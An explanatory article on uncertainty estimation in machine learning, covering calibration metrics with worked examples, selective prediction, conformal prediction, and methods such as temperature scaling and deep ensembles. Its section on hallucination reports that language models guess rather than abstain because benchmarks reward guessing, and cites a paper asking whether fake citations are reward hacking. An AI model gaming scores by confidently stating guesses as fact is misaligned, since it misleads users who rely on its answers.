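# Uncertainty estimation in machine learning: interpretability, calibrated deployment and open-source tools

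## What uncertainty estimates are and how they are scored

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that estimates how likely a system's output is to be wrong. For example, a forecasting model may put the chance of rain at 30 per cent, an image classifier may attach a probability to the label "tumour", and a chat assistant may add a note that a date in its answer could be wrong. Good estimates show users which outputs they can act on and which they should check. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of introductions from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Rudner and Toner (2024) describe the goal as systems that "know what they don't know".

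### Where the numbers come from

A neural network classifier outputs one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one, giving class $k$ the value $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The classifier predicts the class with the largest value, and users commonly read that value as its confidence. The formula does not link this value to how often the prediction is right, so any link has to come from training.

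Training only partly ensures that a network's probabilities are accurate. The usual loss, the negative log-likelihood, penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability, and on average over unlimited data it is lowest when the outputs equal the true probabilities. But on a finite training set, once a network classifies nearly every example correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the probabilities of the correct labels closer to 1, and this extra confidence is not justified on new data. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in the training of a 110-layer network, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities for those images got worse. A much smaller five-layer network of an older design was less accurate, but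 its average confidence closely matched its accuracy.

Language models apply the same softmax to a far larger set of options, the tokens (words or pieces of words) in their vocabulary. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token, a decoding procedure picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, separate four sources of variation: the wording of the input, the model's learned parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding procedure. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model would produce exactly that string.

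The probability a language model gives an answer measures how likely the text is, not how likely the answer is to be true. A popular misconception can be more likely as text than its correction. The same answer can also be worded in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of the capital of France: "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence are three strings but one answer. They therefore have the model answer the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A second program groups the answers by meaning, and the share in the largest group is the confidence. If 35 of 50 sampled answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. Across more than 650 tests, they found this number reliable for nearly all models that had only learned to predict text and that answered directly. Many models with further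 training as assistants were overconfident by the same measure.

Two other ways to estimate confidence do not require the model to answer the same question several times. The first is verbalized confidence, which is written in the model's output, as in "I am 90% sure". The second is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) to predict whether an answer is right. Probes require access to the activations, which users of most commercial systems do not have.

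Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, distinguish confidence, which applies to one particular answer, from uncertainty, which describes the whole spread of possible answers. The two are therefore not exact opposites. A common measure of the spread is entropy, $-\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$, which is zero when all the probability is on one answer. If a model is asked to name any French city, it may spread its probability over dozens of names, so the entropy is high even though almost any answer it gives will be correct.

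### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can be judged on calibration and discrimination, and they can do well on one but poorly on the other. Scores are calibrated if they match how often predictions are right. For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Formally, the probability of being right, given confidence $p$, equals $p$ for every value of $p$. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right predictions from wrong ones, regardless of the scores' exact values.

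Suppose a system gives 100 answers. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 60 of them, and 48 of those are right. It assigns 0.6 to the other 40, and 24 of those are right. The system is overconfident in the first group, where its accuracy is 0.8, and exactly calibrated in the second, where its accuracy is 0.6.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the size of each group:

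$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

The expected calibration error here is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The Brier score is calculated answer by answer, as the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At 0.9, the 48 right answers contribute 0.01 each and the 12 wrong ones 0.81 each. At 0.6, the 24 right answers contribute 0.16 each and the 16 wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 19.8, which divided by 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.198.

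AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The 72 right and 28 wrong answers form 2,016 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 768 pairs and ties in 960, so the AUROC is (768 + 480) / 2,016, or about 0.62, compared with 0.5 for chance.

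A system that gives the same 100 answers and always reports confidence 0.72 has an ECE of zero, because its confidence equals its accuracy. But its scores are useless for deciding which answers to check, because right and wrong answers all get the same confidence.

| Confidence attached to the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.62 |
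| 0.8 for those 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.62 |
| 0.72 for every answer | 0 | 0.2016 | 0.5 |

The middle row shows the scores after the overconfident group is corrected. ECE drops to zero and the Brier score improves, but AUROC stays the same because the correction doesn't change the order of the answers. The Brier score responds to both qualities. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it breaks down into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. In the first row, miscalibration adds 0.006 to the score, while resolution, which measures how well a stronger group is told from a weaker one, subtracts 0.0096. The uncertainty term, 0.2016, depends only on the overall accuracy of 72%, so the score is 0.2016 − 0.0096 + 0.006 = 0.198. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability.

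Some real systems behave much like the constant forecaster. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave mathematics questions to three small open models that write out their reasoning before answering, and asked for a confidence with each answer. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and the scores clustered at high values even for wrong answers. When the researchers trained one of the models with a reward that included the Brier score, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its probability among a few favoured confidence values until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

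Accuracy is also distinct from calibration. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Google's Gemini 3, since superseded, ranked second in accuracy but had an ECE of 0.27, more than twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The paper also expresses such figures as bets. If a model reports 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a user who trusts it would accept odds of 19 to 1 when the fair odds are little better than 2 to 1.

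*The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) points out that ECE changes with the number of groups chosen. In a wide group, overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out. A smoothed version of ECE avoids this choice, but a forecaster that always gives the same confidence can still score well on it. For these reasons, careful studies report ECE together with AUROC and the Brier score.

Even a perfect ECE only shows that predictions are calibrated on average. A forecaster who quotes the yearly frequency of rain every day is calibrated over the year but may be badly off every December. Jessica Hullman (2024), a computer scientist writing on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that calibration is enough, as is commonly claimed, for a decision-maker who has only the prediction to go on. It may not be enough for a doctor who has also talked to the patient. Many sets of individual predictions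 can also be equally well calibrated, so calibration cannot show that a given patient's prediction was the best available.

An estimator can also score well by learning which questions are generally hard, without learning which ones a particular model can answer. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by comparing versions of a model saved at different points in its training, and picking out questions that one version got right and another got wrong. On a full set of quiz questions, confidence taken from the model's own answer probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.886, and an estimator trained on the versions being tested reached 0.890. A gap that was barely visible there became clear on the questions where correctness differed between versions, with 0.760 for the answer probabilities and 0.825 for the trained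 estimator.

### Answering only when confident

The plainest use of a confidence score is to decide when to stay silent. In selective prediction, a system answers if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains, which may mean passing the case to a person or to another system. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1970 on weighing the cost of an error against the cost of a refusal. Two numbers describe the result: the answer rate, and the error rate among the answers given, often called selective risk. (Many papers call the answer rate "coverage", a word that also has another meaning, the share of prediction sets or intervals that contain the true answer.)

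With a threshold of 0.7, the system in the example answers 60 questions and gets 20% of them wrong, compared with 28% if it answers all 100. The constant forecaster can only answer all of the questions or none.

Whether the lower error rate is worth 40 refusals depends on what errors cost. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores this with a threshold $\tau$: a right answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one loses $\tau$, and an abstention counts as zero. The average works out as

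$$\text{utility} = \text{answer rate} \times (\text{accuracy among answers} - \tau)$$

At $\tau = 0.7$ the system's utility is 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.06 per question, three times the 0.02 it would get by answering everything. At $\tau = 0.85$, for a user who can tolerate few errors, the 60 answers marked 0.9 still pass the threshold, but only 80% of them are right, so the utility is −0.03 and abstaining would have been better. With the corrected score of 0.8, the system would have abstained. Discrimination determines how much a system can gain by choosing which questions to answer, but a threshold set in advance falls in the right place only if the scores are calibrated.

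The gains on real tests can be large, but they vary between tests. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares the average token probability of an answer with a second pass in which the same model checks its answer. The paper tested a small open model, Qwen-7B, on school science questions. When the model answered 80% of the questions, the check cut the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1% compared with average token probability. If the user would accept no more than 10% errors, the share of questions the model could answer rose from about 1% to 46%. On a test built around popular misconceptions, the check reduced the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a simpler score, the total token probability of the answer, did better than the check.

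### Chance and ignorance

When a system abstains, what to do next depends on why it is unsure. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data. For example, the outcome of a fair coin toss can't be predicted however much data is collected, and "What is the capital of this country?" has no single answer until the user names the country. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, such as an event after its training ended. The distinction is appealing in practice because it seems to show what would help. More training data or a search can supply missing knowledge, while ambiguity calls for a question to the user.

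Researchers do not agree on exact definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) describe a learner that has narrowed the unknown probability of an event to two options, that it always happens or that it never happens. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining explanations, but close to zero if it means the number of explanations left. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) think the two words are used for too many concepts, and propose starting from the decision at hand and asking how much expected loss new data would remove.

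More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not random, yet cannot be reduced by any amount of the kind of data the system meets in use, although a single observation of another kind would settle it. For example, a factory's inspection model might be unsure which of two codes applies to a part that never appears on the line. A phone call to the supplier would resolve this, even though years of footage would not. The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" remain useful for describing causes, but formulas that split a single score into an aleatoric and an epistemic share need testing like any other method.

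### Three proposed drivers of progress

Advances in uncertainty estimation tend to be attributed to interpretability, especially mechanistic interpretability, to demand from deployment, or to open-source software. Interpretability research studies how models work inside, and mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the internal parts that cause a behaviour. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) illustrates what this research might contribute. Its method pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction with increasing strength, and treats an answer that flips under a weak push as uncertain. On deployment, Guo and colleagues already argued in 2017 that a self-driving car should rely on other sensors when its vision network is unsure, and that a diagnostic system should hand doubtful cases to doctors. The developers of *Torch-Uncertainty*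 (2025), a free library of methods, expect open-source tools to speed up both research and real-world use.

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) write that deployment has made uncertainty a central concern, but that its use in practice remains limited, which they blame on scattered and incompatible code. Their diagnosis needs outside support because they are presenting a software package meant to fix that problem.

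Three kinds of evidence would support a claim that something drove progress, and the most direct is a method in use that came from it. For interpretability, that means an estimator whose design depended on a finding about a model's internals. A probe is a borderline case because it reads activations without explaining them. For demand, it means a method someone built to meet a stated need in a working system. For tools, it means a result or deployment that relied on a shared library.

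It is harder to show a gain over a baseline that lacks the supposed cause. An estimate drawn from activations should beat token probabilities on the same questions, and a team with a shared library should get further than a similar team without one. Hardly anyone runs the second comparison. The choice of baseline matters a great deal. When Hofman and colleagues compared methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a single unmodified network was highly competitive at selective prediction. Several methods clearly beat it at spotting images of a kind absent from its training, including ensembles, which combine separately trained networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and propose common standards for judging their field's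 claims.

The Brier score dates from 1950 and Chow's rule for refusals from 1970. Mechanistic interpretability and open-source machine-learning libraries came decades later, so they cannot explain the origin of either. Timing is weaker evidence for an explanation than against one, because work can follow a development without being influenced by it. Demand can explain at least the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for checking weather forecasts.

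## What theory can guarantee about confidence

The Brier score rewards a forecaster for reporting its true probability, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose an event has true probability $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$. The penalty is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it does not, so the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when $p = q$. If the chance of rain is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21 and reporting 0.9 gives 0.25. Without the squaring, the penalty would be the absolute difference between report and outcome, and the forecaster would do best by reporting 1, with an expected penalty of 0.30 compared with 0.42 for reporting 0.7.

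The negative log-likelihood is also a proper scoring rule, and some researchers use such rules as rewards in later training. But the proof applies to a forecaster that already knows $q$, and a network has to estimate $q$ from limited data.

### Prediction sets that work with any model

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that does not depend on how good the model is. It replaces a single answer with a set of answers, and the set contains the true one at a rate that the user chooses. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. With 99 held-out examples and an error target of 10%, it works as follows:

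1. Set aside 99 labelled examples that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each example a score that is high when the model did badly on it, such as one minus the probability that the model gave the correct label.
3. Sort the scores and find the cutoff, which is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ for $n$ examples and error target $\alpha$. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score.
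4. For a new input, score every possible answer in the same way and output all those at or below the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For a photograph to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.55 for "fox squirrel", 0.25 for "grey squirrel" and 0.12 for "marmot", the set contains the two squirrel labels. A clearer photograph would produce a single label and a blurred one perhaps four. For numerical predictions, the score can be the size of the error, and the output is then an interval of the prediction plus or minus the cutoff.

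The proof works by ranking the new input's score for its true answer together with the 99 held-out scores. If the 100 examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It is therefore among the lowest 90 with probability 90/100, which is exactly when it does not exceed the 90th smallest held-out score and the set contains the true answer. Coverage here is exactly 90% if no scores tie, as *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) confirms, and ties can only raise it.

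This argument doesn't require an accurate model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the guarantee holds even with an extremely poor model or a small held-out sample. Either one makes the sets less useful. If the scores are random noise, each set is a random selection of about 90% of the labels. With eight held-out examples, the formula puts the cutoff at position 9 in a list of eight scores, so the cutoff is treated as infinite and every set contains every label. Coverage therefore resembles calibration, which even a constant forecaster can achieve, while the size of the sets depends on how well the scores discriminate.

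The 90% is also an average over possible held-out samples. For any one sample of 99 independent examples, long-run coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, which falls to about one point with 999 examples.

Exchangeability is the main assumption. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy it, but a hospital's data no longer do if the hospital replaces its scanner after collecting the held-out images. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. Some variants of the method give more weight to held-out examples that resemble the new data, but their guarantee depends on estimating that resemblance correctly.

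### Why coverage cannot hold for every individual

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average across the population. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a predicted range for their blood pressure after treatment. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for everyone under 25, if they were right for more than 95% of older patients.

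Patients would prefer a guarantee that holds for each of them, but earlier theorems, which Barber and colleagues restate, rule out a useful one. If a method guarantees 95% coverage for every individual input, whatever the distribution of the data, its intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input that varies continuously, such as an exact measurement. This is because no finite dataset can exclude the possibility that outcomes behave differently at exactly that input. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimates of a conditional mean or median.

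A weaker requirement is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Errors then affect at most 0.5% of patients, which is at most 5% of any such group even if all the errors fall within it. This makes the intervals very wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions.

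Guarantees are possible for groups that the designer names in advance. For example, the designer can calculate a separate cutoff for each age band, but each band needs its own held-out examples. The choice of score can also help in practice. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the simple score above tends to give too little coverage to hard groups and too much to easy ones. Adaptive prediction sets use a different score, adding labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a cutoff.

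### Adapting the guarantee to free text

Conformal prediction works unchanged on multiple-choice questions, but free-form writing has no fixed list of answers to score. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, a review by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo that extends to early 2026, found 106 studies of conformal methods for language models. For short answers, many of these methods sample several responses from the model and choose among them. The prediction set can then contain only sampled answers, so if the correct answer is not among them, no cutoff can include it.

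For longer responses, some methods delete claims whose confidence falls below a threshold. For each held-out response, they find the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims. With 99 held-out responses, they then use the 90th smallest of these thresholds to filter new text. About nine in ten filtered responses should then contain no false claims. However, the filter may also delete many true claims, and an empty response counts as a success.

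Other methods make the model abstain, often through an extension called conformal risk control. With 99 held-out questions and a 10% target, the developer picks the lowest confidence threshold at which the system gives at most nine wrong answers. This limits the expected number of wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. A system that answers 20 of 100 questions and gets nine wrong meets the target, although 45% of its answers are wrong.

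Free text also weakens the assumptions. Someone has to judge which held-out responses are correct, and the guarantee applies to those judgements even when they are wrong. Ashby and colleagues describe exchangeability as only a mathematical approximation for language. Across 30 methods, those that did not use token probabilities had coverage closer to the target and smaller sets on average. Ashby and colleagues had expected methods that use token probabilities to do best, because these contain more information than the text alone. The studies used different models, tasks and datasets, which may explain some of the difference.

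### Why language models guess

Other theoretical work addresses why language models so often answer when they should abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, to the statistics of training and to the way developers grade models. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

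The statistical part concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that any text generator can double as a classifier of true and false statements. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model would write it with probability above $1/|E|$. Its test is an even mix of valid statements from real text and false ones drawn at random. Then

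$$\text{generation error} \ge 2 \times \text{classification error} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all the statements it accepts and the share of real text that they make up.

The factor of two comes from the test's even mix of valid and false statements. Each false statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with probability above $1/|E|$ if the classifier wrongly accepts it. Valid statements that the classifier wrongly rejects also lead to errors. A calibrated model must give rejected statements about as much probability as they have in real text. Where false statements greatly outnumber valid ones, as with birthdays, which each have 364 wrong dates, most of that probability goes to false ones.

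Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If the model gave accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling their probabilities would lower the training loss, so training should remove the discrepancy. A small $\delta$ is a much weaker condition than a low ECE, since even a model that spreads its probability evenly over all statements satisfies it.

The theory predicts a minimum error rate for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen only once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. The full theorem subtracts correction terms that shrink slowly as the training set grows. They lower the 20% bound to about 8% with a million training examples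 and about 19% with a billion, before any allowance for $\delta$.

"Calibration" here concerns how likely a model is to write each statement, not the confidence it attaches to an answer. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to all others never hallucinates. Its text probabilities are miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, but it could still report perfectly calibrated confidence in its answers.

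According to the second part of the argument, later training does not remove the problem because most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined most questions and got only 20.8% wrong, but it ranked lower on accuracy because it got 16.0% right.

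Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence threshold. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 (the 2025 version misprints it as 2). An answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. Up to a change of scale, this is the abstention score from the previous section. What Kalai and colleagues add is that the question itself should state the penalty, and that established benchmarks should adopt it.

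The tests of the proposal used four models, which newer ones have since replaced. In a simple check, each model answered twice and abstained if it classified the two answers as inconsistent. The table gives scores without the check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
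| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When wrong answers were penalized, the check raised every score, whether or not the question stated the scoring rule. Stating the rule made the models abstain more on their own, but not enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to answer nothing.

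### Objections to the argument

The experiment shows which scoring rule favours an existing remedy, but not that benchmark scoring caused the models to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them empirically. A companion article, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They influence models indirectly, because developers use the scores to select models and training methods.

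*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses two other candidate causes of hallucination alongside this argument. One is a proof that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. The other is the tendency of human raters, whose preferences guide later training, to favour responses that agree with them. Kalai and colleagues reply to claims that hallucination is inevitable by noting that a model can always abstain. That is correct, but it leaves open how much less useful a model would be if it abstained often enough to avoid hallucinating.

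The statistical part also has gaps. Authors and websites usually mention a publication many times, so few references should appear only once in training data, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues accept this and suggest that networks store such facts poorly. The example does not contradict their theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, but it shows that the share of facts seen only once leaves out an important source of errors. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the bound, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, becomes uninformative for a large enough training corpus without an added assumption about how probable different facts are.

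Experiments support the link between calibration and hallucination. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) describes work by Miao and Kearns, who gave selected training examples extra weight so that the model concentrated its probability on facts it had learned well. This deliberate miscalibration cut hallucinations by up to 40%.

The penalty rule is also easier to justify as a test than as a training method. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) accepts that the rule is correct for a rational agent. But if a model starts by answering nearly everything and loses points on average, training on the rule can push it towards answering nothing, and the training signal that would correct this fades as the model answers less. People also rarely state a confidence threshold in ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

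### When calibration is enough for good decisions

Thresholds such as 0.75 turn a probability into an action. As the previous section noted, calibration is enough to make this safe for someone who knows only the forecast. Suppose that treating a patient carries a loss of 1 unit, leaving an ill patient untreated carries a loss of 4, and treatment always works. If the chance of illness is $p$, the average loss from not treating is $4p$, so a doctor should treat when $p$ is above 0.25. With calibrated forecasts, a share $p$ of the patients given forecast $p$ are ill. The calculation is therefore right for each such group, and no other rule that uses only the forecast has a lower average loss. Hullman remarks that, put this way, the result borders on a tautology.

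Calibration also lets the doctor predict the loss from a policy. Of 100 patients with a forecast of 0.2, 20 are ill, so leaving them all untreated leads to a loss of 80 units, as the forecasts imply. In *Three Types of Calibration using Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2026) give two reasons to want calibration. It makes estimates of loss accurate, and it means that forecasts come true at the stated rate. For events with two outcomes, suitable definitions of these two properties are equivalent, but with more outcomes, guaranteeing both requires a stronger condition. For example, a system can be calibrated in its most likely diagnosis and still misstate the chance of a rarer disease on which the treatment depends.

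The result fails once the doctor has information that the model lacks. Suppose half of those 100 patients have a rash that is missing from the model's inputs, and 18 of the 20 ill patients are among them. Treating only the patients with a rash costs 50 units and the two missed cases cost 8, for a total of 58, compared with 80 for following the calibrated forecast alone. Hospitals often keep a doctor involved because they expect the doctor to have such information.

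Poor individual predictions can also produce a calibrated record. Hullman notes that some algorithms stay calibrated over a long sequence, for instance by adding noise to their predictions, even when an adversary picks the outcomes.

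## Comparisons of methods for classifiers and regression models

Researchers run experiments to compare methods of estimating confidence, because no theorem shows which method will work best on a new task, and even conformal prediction is useful only with good scores. Most of these experiments use classifiers, which choose among fixed labels, or regression models, which predict numbers.

### How the main methods work

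Temperature scaling corrects the confidence of a trained network by dividing all its logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the top class a probability of 0.87, and a temperature of 2 lowers this to 0.67. Developers pick the temperature that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out labelled examples, which takes a fraction of a second. The predicted class stays the same because division does not change the order of the logits. With only two classes, the ranking of inputs by confidence also stays the same, so the AUROC does not change.

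A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that have the same design but were trained from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to be similar where the training data determines the answer and to differ where it does not, so the spread of the predictions serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) used ten networks, each requiring a full training run, as a fast substitute for simulating a crash into a car's bumper beam. It reported each prediction as the average of the ten outputs, plus or minus two standard deviations.

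Monte Carlo dropout gets varied predictions from a single network by leaving dropout on after training and running each input through the network many times. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, and developers normally disable it once training ends. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes Monte Carlo dropout as simple and says it takes little compute to train, but notes that the networks dropout produces resemble each other, the results depend on the dropout rate, and the method underestimates uncertainty for inputs unlike the training data.

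The Laplace approximation is a Bayesian method, so it treats a network's weights (its learned parameters) as uncertain. Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution over possible weights and updates it with the training data to get a posterior distribution. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for a large network, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on the trained weights. This distribution is narrower in directions where changing the weights would raise the training loss more sharply. The full version needs a table with an entry for every pair of weights, which is a trillion entries for a million weights. People therefore often apply the method only to the network's last layer.

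Evidential networks estimate uncertainty due to limited evidence in a single pass, by outputting an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. Evidence of 1 and 1 for two classes gives each a probability of 0.5, as does evidence of 100 and 100, but the larger total indicates many similar examples with mixed outcomes. Training examples have labels but no record of how much evidence supports them, so the amounts depend heavily on the design of the loss function.

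| Method | Cost of training | Cost of each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One run, plus a fraction of a second | One pass |
| Deep ensemble | One run per network | One pass per network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run | Many passes |
| Laplace approximation | One run, plus a calculation of how the loss curves | One pass and a formula, or many passes |
| Evidential network | One run with a special loss | One pass |

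### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty in two

A standard formula divides an ensemble's uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Suppose $M$ networks give distributions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ over the possible labels, with average $\bar p$. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_y \bar p(y)\log \bar p(y) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_y p_m(y)\log \bar p(y)$$

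Replacing $\log \bar p(y)$ with $\log p_m(y) - \log\frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)}$ gives

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_y p_m(y)\log\frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)}$$

The first term is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, which researchers interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The second term measures how far those predictions are from their average. It is never negative and is zero only if all the networks agree, so researchers interpret it as epistemic uncertainty.

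For example, suppose one network gives a tumour a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.53. If both networks had given 0.5, the total would still be 1 bit, but the formula would attribute all of it to the data.

The formula can attribute uncertainty to the wrong source. Two networks may both give 0.5 because the image is of a kind absent from their training data, and the formula then counts this epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric. The epistemic term also misses mistakes that the networks share, because it measures their disagreement.

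Regression models measure uncertainty with variance instead of entropy. If two networks predict 30 and 34, each with an estimated noise variance of 9, the total variance is 13, the sum of the noise variance (9) and the variance of the two predictions (4).

### Tests under distribution shift

Guo et al. (2017) found that temperature scaling worked very well on test data that resembled the training data. It cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible correction, which multiplied the logits by a full matrix, raised the ECE to 25.49%. With 100 classes, this correction has 10,100 parameters, and the researchers had only 5,000 held-out images to fit them.

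Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how well uncertainty estimates hold up when test data differs from training data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling had a low ECE under mild distortion but a much higher ECE under strong distortion, because a temperature that suits clear images is too low for blurred ones. Ensembles of ten networks did best under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

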